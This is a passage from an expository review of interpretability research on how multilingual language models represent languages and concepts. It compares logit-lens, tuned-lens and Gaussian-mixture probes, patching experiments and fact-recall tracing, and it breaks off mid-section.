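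*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* avoids the first problem by leaving out translations from or into English. Its 16,146 translation prompts cover nine other languages, and English is included only as a possible reading. English competes with the requested language most strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, a more multilingual open model in which the requested language rises earlier. All three have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the order. The lens shows more competing languages in the cloze task, where the model has to find the word itself, than in copying, especially in Llama 2 and Aya-23. In the models tested, further training to follow instructions made little difference to the amount of English.

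The English phase can persist through much of training. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a language model for Southeast Asia, repeated the Chinese cloze task at successive points in the training of two 7-billion-parameter models. In both, the preference for English was weak at layer 20 and clear around layer 24, and deeper layers shifted to Chinese. English was generally less probable in the model with multilingual training than in the one trained only on parallel text (passages paired with their translations).

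Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found an English stage in more recent models and separated it from the content of the answer. They used activation patching on translation prompts, copying the last token's hidden state from a prompt that asks for English into one that asks for another language. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer in English. It made no measurable difference whether the copied state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. The same sentence gave a better result than an unrelated one only from layer 17 onward. Switching the output to a language other than English mostly required a state from layers 22 to 24, and worked less often.

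| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between close languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The numbers in the last three columns are the layers at which each effect begins. The copied states came from prompts requesting English answers, so patching alone doesn't show that a model asked for Khmer also passes through an English stage. But a logit-lens check, which involves no copying, supports the same order. If Qian and Scherrer are right that a state can favour English before it encodes any particular word, English words read from the middle layers would partly reflect a general preference for English tokens, and wouldn't necessarily mean that the model has translated the answer.

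### When the answer depends on the country

Most of these tests use words that mean the same thing in every language, so they can't show whether leaning toward English changes a model's answers. Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect using 49 questions whose answers depend on the country. They first asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese to get two reference answers. They then asked in Japanese about "our country" and tracked the probability of both answers through the layers.

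When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered 英語 (English), while Swallow and LLM-jp answered 日本語 (Japanese). Across all the questions asked in Japanese, Llama 2 favored the American answers through most of its middle layers and shifted towards the Japanese ones only near the end. The other two models favored the Japanese answers from earlier layers. When the questions were in English, all three models favored the American answers.

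Llama 2's mistake can't have come from translating its answer into Japanese, because 英語 is a correct Japanese word for "English". Unlike a question about the capital of Canada, the test question didn't specify a country, and the model assumed the wrong one. The test therefore shows that an English-centric model may fill a gap with an American assumption, but not that it recalls a fully specified fact through English.

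## Is the English in the model or in the reading method?

The logit lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so even a language-neutral concept would appear as "flower", "fleur", "花" or some mixture of them. To find out how much of the English comes from the lens, researchers have examined the geometry of the hidden states and read the same states with other methods.

### A model with two words

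Imagine a model whose hidden states contain only two numbers and whose vocabulary contains only two words. The output matrix has one row for each word:

flower = (1, 0)

花 = (0.6, 0.8)

The first number stands for the concept of a flower, and both words have some of it. The second is a Chinese component, which only 花 has. Now take the state (3, 0), which contains the concept and no language component. Its scores are

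flower: 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3.0

花: 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8

Softmax turns this gap of 1.2 into probabilities of 77% for the English word and 23% for the Chinese word. If a late layer then adds 2 to the Chinese component, the state becomes (3, 2), the scores become 3.0 and 3.4, and the lens gives the Chinese word a probability of 60%.

The late layer only added (0, 2). It didn't use the English word, and it could have made the same addition if the vocabulary had contained no English. On a chart, though, this would look like translation, because the English word scores highest until the Chinese word overtakes it.

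Whether we should call (3, 0) "English" depends on what we mean by that. The state points in the same direction as the row for "flower", so its nearest word is English. But it contains nothing specific to English, such as the word's spelling or a shade of meaning that 花 lacks. Comparing the state with the output matrix isn't enough to separate these two descriptions, because we would also have to know what later layers do with the state.

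The example assumes that training places the English word closest to the bare concept. In a more balanced model, the rows might be (0.8, −0.6) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6) for 花. The state (3, 0) would then score 2.4 for both words and read as half English and half Chinese. So the lens could show less English in a balanced model even if its middle layers worked exactly like Llama 2's.

The percentages also depend on details of the calculation. Doubling the length of the state to (6, 0) raises the English share from 77% to 92%, although the state's direction stays the same. The rescaling step in the logit lens normally removes such differences in length, but Trinley and colleagues left it out when they read Aya-23. They also applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, and this threshold could hide a language that was present throughout at a low probability.

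### Token energy and the concept space

Wendler and colleagues were aware that the lens might mislead them, so they also measured how much of a hidden state has anything to do with output words. They call this measure token energy:

E(h)² = mean squared cosine between h and the rows of the output matrix / mean squared cosine between the rows themselves

A token energy of 100% means the state is as closely aligned with the vocabulary as a typical token. When the largest Llama 2 translated into Chinese, token energy stayed around 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% just as the lens switched from English to Chinese. Token energy is a square root, so 20% means the mean squared cosine was only 4% of the value for tokens.

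The two-word model has a token energy of 20% if we add a third number that neither word uses and set it to 15. Without the rescaling step, the state (3, 0, 15) gets the same scores as (3, 0), so the lens still shows 77% English. But almost all of the state's length now comes from the third number, which doesn't affect the scores. Real models aren't divided this cleanly. The rows of Llama 2's output matrix span all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly, with a quarter of the directions accounting for half of the variance.

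Wendler and colleagues take the low token energy as support for their view that the middle layers hold concepts that lean towards English, in a "concept space". On their account, the first 40 of the 80 layers mainly work out the meaning of the input, for instance by joining word pieces into words. The model works in the concept space from layer 41 to layer 70, and the last ten layers discard what isn't needed to predict the next token, which raises the token energy.

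The model does not seem to translate into English and then restart from the English word. If it had reduced its state to an English word by the middle layers, token energy should rise there, as it does later when the model settles on a Chinese word. Instead, token energy stays flat during the English phase. The state must also keep track of the context and the requested language, which an English word does not contain.

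This argument rules out a state that contains only an English word, but it doesn't rule out every form of translation. Token energy is an average over the whole vocabulary, so a state could contain a complete English word along with a lot of other information and still have low energy. Later layers might then use the English part. The contrast between the phases is also modest, because token energy reaches only 30% even in the final layers. Wendler and colleagues allow that English may be a pivot in meaning, though not in actual words.

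They also mapped the states' paths through the layers, and the paths pass through a cluster of English words before they reach a Chinese one. The distances on this map come from the probabilities that the lens assigns, so the map has the same bias as the lens and isn't direct evidence of a detour.

### Should researchers train the lens?

The logit lens skips every layer after the one it reads, which amounts to assuming that those layers add nothing to the running sum. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues argue in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that this assumption makes the lens unreliable. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, the average probability that the lens gives each token differed from the final layer's average by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differ by less than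 0.01 bits.

The lens thus favors some tokens regardless of the text. If those tokens were mostly English, the lens would show English for almost any prompt, but the measure doesn't identify their language.

The logit lens did even worse on BLOOM, where its top token in more than half of the layers was often just the token the model had been given. If the lens finds no English in BLOOM's middle layers, this may only mean it finds nothing useful there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, applies the lens only to the last ten layers. It treats the results as showing what can be decoded from a state, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

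To correct the bias, Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which are trained to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens has much less bias and gives usable predictions for BLOOM. It also seems to rely on information the model uses. At one layer of a Pythia model, removing the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to change the model's output most (a rank correlation of 0.89).

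Wendler and colleagues nevertheless chose the untrained lens. When a prompt requires a Chinese answer, the model's final prediction is Chinese, so a lens trained to match that prediction learns to turn middle-layer states into Chinese. They argue that this training would "optimize away" the English detour they were looking for.

The two-word model shows how this could happen. Let the third number be 15 when the question is in Chinese and −15 when it is in English, and suppose that a late layer adds the Chinese component only when the number is 15. A tuned lens for a middle layer can learn the correction

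new Chinese component = old Chinese component + third number / 15 + 1

This adds 2 for a Chinese question and nothing for an English one. The tuned lens therefore treats (3, 0, 15) as (3, 2) and shows 60% Chinese, although the model hasn't added the Chinese component yet. This is a correct forecast of the output but a misleading description of the middle layer.

A raw lens can show English because English words happen to lie near a concept. A tuned lens has learned to predict what comes next, so it can miss English that is in the model. Finding English with a well-trained tuned lens would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the English is in the model, but not finding it would prove little.

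The text used to train the lens also matters. In *Indic-TunedLens*, Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens on English and ten Indian languages for Sarvam-1, a small model specialized in Indian languages. On a Hindi exam question about monopolies, a standard tuned lens leaned towards English tokens, while theirs increasingly showed Hindi ones. This is only one question, but it suggests that the language a lens shows can depend partly on the text it was trained on.

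A larger test compared Indic-TunedLens with the logit lens on 215 to 277 exam questions in each of ten languages. It measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. In the first 15 layers, the logit lens matched less than 2% of the time for most Indian languages. Indic-TunedLens matched 11% of the time in Telugu and 10% in Gujarati at layer 1, and between 3% and 6% for the Indian languages in layers 5 to 20.

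Panchal and colleagues conclude that Indian languages are hard to read because of a projection problem, meaning that the model has the information but the output matrix can't read it from the early layers. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. They trained the lens to match the final prediction, so it should score better on a test of that match. The relatively high scores at layer 1 may not reflect meaning, because a lens can learn which token usually follows the current one. In the middle layers, even the better lens matches the final prediction only 3% to 6% of the time, so the test doesn't show which language those layers are closest to.

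### Three probes on the same hidden states

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut compared the raw logit lens and the tuned lens with a probe that doesn't use the output matrix. They tested up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to the multilingual Apertus, in up to 27 languages. They trained their tuned lenses on equal amounts of text from each of the 27 languages, which should reduce the problem that Panchal and colleagues point to.

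Their third probe is a Gaussian mixture. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from at most 100 texts per language and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states. A new state h then gets a probability for each language L:

q(L) = density of h under L / sum of its densities under all the languages

This probability is high if h resembles the states that texts in language L usually produce, regardless of which words are near h. In the two-word model, the third number of the state clusters around 15 for Chinese questions and around −15 for English ones, so the Gaussian-mixture probe would classify (3, 0, 15) as Chinese with near certainty.

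| Probe | What the reading is based on | Reading of (3, 0, 15) | Language it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Closeness to the output vectors of words | 77% English | The one whose words lie nearest the concept |
| Tuned lens | A forecast of the final prediction | 60% Chinese | The language of the answer |
| Gaussian mixture | Similarity to states from texts in each language | Almost 100% Chinese | The language of the prompt |

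All three readings of this state are correct as measurements. They conflict only if we assume that a hidden state has a single language.

Bayazit and colleagues tested the probes on 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English, and on sentences translated into many languages. Because these texts have no fixed list of possible next words, the team tested the two lenses by generating short continuations from a middle layer's predictions and using a language-identification program to classify them.

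They then compared the results using these measures:

- Dominance is the highest probability that a probe gives to any language.
- Pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the prompt (in translation, from the source or target language).
- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

Suppose that for a Turkish question, one probe gives 50% Turkish, 30% English and 20% French, and another gives 35% Turkish, 45% English and 20% French. Dominance is 50% for the first probe and 45% for the second. The second result counts as a pivot to English, so the probes disagree, although the probabilities of Turkish and English each differ by only 15 points between them. Pivot rate and agreement can therefore make a small difference look like a complete reversal.

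The raw lens gave much more probability to English than the other probes did. It also gave more to English on the exam questions than in translation tests, where the researchers counted only the known translations of a word. The tuned lens moved probability to the language of the question and left little for other languages. Bayazit and colleagues think this shift may partly reflect the problem Wendler and colleagues warned about.

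The raw lens and the Gaussian mixture differed most between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, especially in moderately multilingual models. In Llama 3.1, the raw lens still showed a lot of English in those layers, while the Gaussian mixture already favored the language of the question. In Apertus, both gave little probability to English. The study describes most of these differences in words and charts, so it is better suited to ranking the probes than to estimating exactly how much English each one adds.

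Agreement was low throughout training in OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models for which the researchers had earlier versions. They compared ten versions of each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. Agreement was especially low for Apertus. This does not contradict the result on the exam questions, because two probes can give English equally little probability on average and still rank different languages first for a particular prompt. In Apertus, the Gaussian mixture sometimes ranked a language first that was neither English nor the language of the question.

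The probes also gave different timelines for OLMo 2. Dominance was high from the earliest version under the Gaussian mixture, but took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle under the lens. Confident pivots, in which a language other than the prompt's received at least 60%, were rare under the Gaussian mixture, but moderately common and slowly increasing under the lens. In Apertus, both probes showed a sharp change between 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 90%.

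The results changed little with the subject of the exam questions or the set of languages, except that dominance fell and pivots became more common when there were more languages to choose from, as one would expect.

### A problem with the Gaussian mixture

The Gaussian mixture learns from the language of the prompt, much as the tuned lens learns from the language of the output, so it isn't neutral even though it bypasses the vocabulary. The exam questions can't separate the influence of the prompt's language from that of the output's, because each question and its expected answer are in the same language.

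Before fitting the distributions, Bayazit and colleagues also discarded part of the hidden state, keeping only the directions that account for 98% of the variance. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested a related method with the same cutoff on 21 models. In most of the BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, the cutoff left only two dimensions, out of a thousand or more, at the layer where languages appeared most mixed.

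They then trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a text from its hidden states. With ten languages, guessing would be right 10% of the time. At the layers where the languages appeared most mixed, classifiers that used the directions the method had kept did no better than guessing, but those that used the directions it had discarded were right 96% to 99% of the time. The languages had appeared mixed because the method had removed the information that distinguished them.

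This can happen because a few directions in a hidden state vary enormously for reasons unrelated to language. If the two-word model had a fourth number that ranged evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, that number would account for over 99% of the variance. The cutoff would then discard the third number, even though it identifies the language perfectly.

None of the 12 models that Bayazit and colleagues tested is among these 21, so their results don't necessarily have this flaw. It matters most where their Gaussian mixture found low dominance, as in the early and middle layers of Apertus. Low dominance there could mean either that the model mixes its languages or that the cutoff removed the information that separates them. The flaw is less likely to explain a confident and correct reading, because that requires some information about the language to survive the cutoff.

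### Which claims survive a change of probe

The same middle-layer states of an English-centric model can decode as English with the raw lens and as Turkish with the other two probes, so the claim that these layers are simply in English doesn't hold. English words are still often the nearest ones to these states in the output matrix, but that doesn't show that the model uses those words. Evidence that a preference for English affects the output has to come from interventions, such as the steering experiments of Schut and colleagues or the patching experiments of Qian and Scherrer, which don't depend on reading words from a state.

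The effect of the training mix is better supported, because it also appears without the lens. Under the Gaussian mixture, Llama 2 pivots partly to English and partly to other languages, while Apertus pivots almost entirely to languages other than English. OLMo 2 doesn't fit the pattern. Its training data was mostly English, yet the Gaussian mixture finds a clearly dominant language in nearly every layer and few confident pivots. OLMo 2 may keep its languages separate instead of drawing them all towards English.

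An entirely different method also provides evidence that models share more across languages in their middle layers than at either end. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages. They approximated each model's computation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages. In the 12-layer models, features were shared most evenly in the middle layers, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern. So sharing doesn't require English, although a feature that is active in every language need not represent the meaning of a word. Models with only four layers didn't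 show the pattern.

A hidden state can also lie close to its counterparts in other languages and still show which language it came from. Besides the flawed method, Holmström and colleagues examined each token's nearest neighbors in the full hidden state. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, tokens often had neighbors from other languages, even though a classifier could identify the language almost perfectly from the same models' hidden states.

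Most of these tests measure only which language a state resembles, and a state can resemble a language without containing the answer. In the two-word model, the state (0, 2) has no flower concept, yet it scores 0 for "flower" and 1.6 for 花 and reads as 83% Chinese. When Bayazit and colleagues classified continuations by language, an English sentence would have counted as English whether it named Toronto or Ottawa as Canada's capital. The Gaussian mixture doesn't use the answer, and the accuracy that Panchal and colleagues report is agreement with the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is right.

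The disagreement between probes therefore doesn't undermine the finding that "Ottawa" was readable in Llama 2's middle layers. But this finding is better evidence that the model had retrieved the right city than that it had done so in English.

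## Do languages share one representation of a concept?

Most patching experiments on shared concepts have the model translate single words, a task in which a change of concept is easy to tell from a change of language.

### A book in a prompt about a lemon

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, each with five solved examples. In the source prompt, the model has to translate the German word *Buch* ("book") into Italian, and in the target prompt, the French word *citron* ("lemon") into Chinese. Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, so the next token begins the translation. The researchers copied the hidden state of this last token from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. They then measured the probability of four answers: "lemon" and "book", each in Chinese and in Italian. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts with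 different words.

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | Change from the normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 (lemon in Chinese) | None |
| 12 to 16 | *limone* (lemon in Italian) | Language |
| 17 to 31 | *libro* (book in Italian) | Language and concept |

Up to layer 11, the last token's state seems to contain nothing specific to the translation. Patching in states from prompts with random words in random languages did no harm at these layers either, as long as the prompts had the same format. From layer 12, the state specifies the output language but doesn't yet contain the concept, which the model still takes from the French word, so it produces "lemon" in Italian. A few layers later, the state contains the concept too, and the patch replaces both language and concept. In this task, Llama 2 therefore determines the language before the concept, although a parallel study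 of factual recall found the opposite order.

Patching did not make the model output 书, the Chinese word for "book", at any layer. The last token's state already encodes the output language by the time it encodes the concept, so the patch copies both.

### Independent or entangled?

These results would fit either independent or entangled representations of concept and language. If the two are entangled, the model has a state for *Buch* and another for *citron* but none for the concept alone, so it needs a separate circuit to translate from each language into every other. Ten languages would need 90 translation circuits, whereas independent representations would need only ten circuits for producing words, one per language.

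In the simplest form of independence, a representation is the sum z = z_concept + z_language. The two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, so either can change without affecting the other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a causal definition of independence, in which two concepts are separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. With a suitable way of measuring angles, separable concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions.

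Dumas and colleagues next patched the word itself, replacing the state of the last token of *citron* with that of *Buch* from a chosen layer through the final one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered 书 with high probability. This result doesn't decide between the hypotheses, because a model with entangled representations could have produced the same answer through its German–Chinese circuit.

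To test whether concept and language are represented independently, the experiment averaged the model's states for the same concept from five source prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If they are independent, the concept keeps its full strength in the average, while each language's part shrinks to a fifth. If they are entangled, the average is a mixture of five words, none of them French, and the model should translate it less accurately than a state from a single prompt.

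In fact, the Chinese word became more probable. A language-independent concept would explain this if each state also contains some error, for instance because a word is ambiguous or the model represents it poorly. If the errors in five languages are unrelated, averaging the states reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its original size. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not help, as expected if the errors come mostly from the German word that all five prompts share.

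The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen were less likely to produce the target concept in the source language when the patch was at the last token. These models may determine language and concept closer to the same time.

The averaging test has two weaknesses. In the main experiment, one of the five input languages was Chinese, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. Averaging also need not destroy entangled states. If each language's version of a concept had its own directions, all five versions would remain in the average at reduced strength, and the model might still produce 书 from them. A shared concept is a simpler explanation, though, because the model would otherwise have to run several translation circuits at once, in a prompt whose examples are all in French and Chinese.

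### Can a model describe the average?

The translation test covers only the first token of the answer, so Dumas and colleagues also had models write whole definitions. The prompt lists words with their definitions and ends with a word that has none, such as "ant". The researchers replaced that word's states with the averaged states of another concept and let the model continue. They then used a separate language model to measure how similar the result was to dictionary definitions of the inserted concept.

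In English, Chinese and French, Llama 2's definitions of averaged concepts were about as good as, or better than, the ones it wrote when given the word. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts, so the model seems to build a similar representation for both tasks.

The words all named simple things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. So their results can't show whether a shared representation keeps distinctions that only some languages make, like the one between *fleuve* and *rivière*.

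### How the concept reaches the last token

The last token must get the concept from an earlier position through attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. They placed words such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing") in sequences of random tokens, and tested whether a head's output raised the probability of the token after next. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has reached "w" must be carrying information about more than the next token.

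In Llama 2 7B, these word-copying heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, which is where Dumas and colleagues patched. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring ones, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens made the model worse at copying nonsense, and it began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the word-copying heads output meanings that don't depend on the language.

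### When does the shared space form?

Tests on a finished model can't show whether it started with separate concepts for each language and merged them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test on 26 successive versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained on 4 trillion tokens of mainly European languages. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the averages, which avoids the Chinese problem. For a French-to-English prompt, this left seven languages and 42 translation directions. They used 398 nouns with human translations and checked whole words instead of first tokens.

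For most language pairs, the model produced the patched concept at least as reliably as when it was asked to translate the word directly. This was already true of the first version, which had seen about 48 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of the training total. Matching direct translation is easy at that stage, because the model still tended to copy words instead of translating them. But patches from a single language were not far ahead of the averages, so there was no sign of a long period in which concepts were tied to one language.

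The experiment also bears on whether the shared space is English. Körner and colleagues made a second set of patches from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. When the output was English, these patches worked best at first. When the output was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the averages and sometimes worse, even though English made up half of EuroLLM's text in the first 90% of training. This is only moderate evidence against the English-space hypothesis, because each average combined dozens of states while the English patch used only one.

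In OLMo 2, which learned almost entirely from English, the English patches generally did beat the averages. The researchers tested this model only with English output, where an English patch might have an advantage anyway. But other evidence also suggests that sharing depends on the training text. In EuroLLM, patching improved on direct translation most for English output, less for Chinese and least for Russian. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured the overlap between the concepts active in English sentences and those active in their Mandarin translations. The excess overlap was close to zero in GPT-2, an early model trained mostly on English, and higher in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

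### Does averaging improve translation?

Körner and colleagues had native speakers review the patched outputs in English, Chinese and Russian, and found that some of the improvement didn't come from better translation. The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without a patch, EuroLLM could answer "avocado", but when patched with the average, it answered "attorney", which matched the answer key. Its answer for the Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow" in the same way, although both translations are correct. The model also copied the French *tour* unchanged into English until a patch made it answer "tower".

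In these cases the average selects the sense that words in several languages share. That weakens the claim that averaging improves a model's translations, but it's hard to see how the average could select a shared sense without a shared concept. Words for "lawyer" in Polish, Finnish and Chinese have little in common except their meaning, and the model must be able to recover that meaning from the average.

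Many wrong answers were also close to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". With English as the output language, patched translations were wrong more often for rare words than for common ones, and for some rare words they were almost never right. For the rarest French and Spanish words, the averages did worse than direct translation. The model may have learned a word well enough in French to translate it into English without connecting it to the same concept in Finnish or Chinese.

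### A default towards English

A model can share concepts between languages and still be biased toward English when it produces words. In Gemma 3 4B, the switch to English that Qian and Scherrer found at layer 16 acts much like the language part in the sum above. They took the average state from prompts for English output, subtracted the average from prompts for output in another language, and added the difference to the last token's state. This switched the output to English about as well as replacing the whole state did.

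The default may extend to other well-resourced languages in Latin script. When the model translates from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the logit lens gives Latin-script tokens about 50% of the probability up to layer 15, 81% at layer 17 and 94% at layer 19. When it translates into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stay at 10% or less through layer 23, then reach 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Qian and Scherrer therefore describe an "English and high-resource Latin default".

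The evidence is much stronger for English than for other languages. Some of the Latin-script probability in the Nynorsk prompts is English, because English function words alone reach 47% at layer 22 before falling to 3%. In the patching experiments, only one comparison supports extending the result beyond English, and it uses German as the new output language.

Such a default might also explain why Llama 2 switched so early to Italian, a well-resourced language in Latin script. Dumas and colleagues could change its output from Chinese to Italian at layer 12, whereas in Gemma most switches to languages other than English required layers 22 to 24. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different models, and one translated single words while the other translated sentences.

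Qian and Scherrer found the same order of steps in a reading test. They chose multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the last token's state from the successful run into the failed one. Accuracy was 22% when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. When the state came from an unrelated question, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. This shows that an answer can move between languages, but each answer was a letter from A to D, so the state could have carried the letter without any concept from the text.

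### The opposite of "small" in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reached similar conclusions without using the logit lens. The researchers approximated the model's computation with features, as Harrasse and colleagues later did for smaller models, and traced how one feature influenced another. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and led to a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question.

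Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential features for every prompt. The circuits were therefore similar but not identical.

The researchers then changed the operation, the word and the language one at a time. When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each question. Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. These results are more direct evidence than an average that the three parts are independent, although the synonym experiment needed features at six times their normal strength.

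English still had a special role at the output. The shared features for "large" often acted more strongly on the English word than on the French or Chinese one, which depended more on language-specific features. Harrasse and colleagues found a related pattern in their own models, where dominant languages had fewer features that were active on most of their tokens, as one would expect if English is the default and needs less explicit marking. Both findings fit a language-neutral space with an English bias at the output better than a space that is English throughout.

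### Neurons that move states towards the shared region

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the components that bring a hidden state into the shared region. Part of each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector v to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation α. The researchers scored a neuron by how much closer it moved the state to the center of the shared region:

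score = similarity(h + αv, center) − similarity(h, center)

They averaged this score over many sentences. For each language, they switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the first 20 layers of Llama 3 8B, about 0.2% of all its neurons. Normally, a sentence's state in the middle layers is more similar to its English translation's state than to an unrelated English sentence's. Switching off these neurons sharply reduced that difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

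The model also got worse at answering factual questions. The table covers questions on which it originally scored above 0.5 for word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | Original score | Change with transfer neurons off | Change with random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
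| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that models need to reach the shared region to answer, but the differences between languages don't fit this conclusion well. Dutch and Italian states start out close to English ones, and they stayed relatively close with the neurons off. Japanese and Korean states start further away and don't fully converge with the English ones even in the middle layers. If the damage came from failing to reach the shared region, it should have been greatest for Japanese and Korean, but it was smallest for them. The neurons may have another function that Dutch and Italian answers depend on.

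The study also can't show whether the shared region is English or neutral, because the researchers assumed that it was centered on English. They defined its center as the average of English states and states from the other language.

### Why a shared concept isn't yet a shared fact

In the translation experiments, the prompt already contains the concept, so the model only has to recognize *Buch* and produce 书. To name the capital of Canada, the model also has to get from Canada to Ottawa, which the prompt doesn't mention. The Claude experiment comes closer to this, since "large" wasn't in the prompt either. But a model can learn the opposite of "small" from ordinary text in any of the three languages, whereas an obscure fact may appear in only one language in its training text.

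Anthropic suggests that shared features would allow Claude to learn something in one language and use it in another. It also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, but this comparison does not test whether a particular fact carries over. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models shared features across languages in the middle layers but still did better in English than in other languages, even when all the languages had equal shares of the training text.

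A model could share a concept across languages without sharing a fact about it. Suppose a neuron supplies "Ottawa" when its input exceeds 1. The concept of Canada contributes 0.8 in every language. The English part of the hidden state adds 0.3, because the model learned the fact from English text, and the Japanese part adds nothing. The input is then 1.1 for an English question, which activates the neuron, but only 0.8 for a Japanese one. This model would pass the averaging test for "Canada" and translate the name correctly, but it would fail to recall the capital in Japanese.

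## How is a fact retrieved when the question is not in English?

Researchers first worked out how models recall facts in English, and later checked whether the same steps occur in other languages.

### Three steps in English

Each layer adds two things to a hidden state:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The attention heads produce a(l) by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part of the layer (often called an MLP) produces m(l) by working on each token separately.

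Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter for a fact. Some researchers use this term for activation patching in general, but here it means a version in which every run has the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers, predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all of its hidden states.
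- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one of the saved states back.

The effect of a state is the probability that it restores:

effect = P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At this position, the feed-forward parts had a much larger effect (up to 6.6 points) than attention (1.6 points). The last token of the prompt was also important in the late layers, where attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts recall properties of the subject as the model processes its name, and that attention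 later copies this information to the last token.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the copying with attention knockout. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with softmax. Setting a token's score to −∞ makes its weight zero, because exp(−∞) = 0, so the head can't use information from that token. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to certain words over several neighboring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

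They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, another English model. Blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. Together with other tests, this led to a three-step account of recall:

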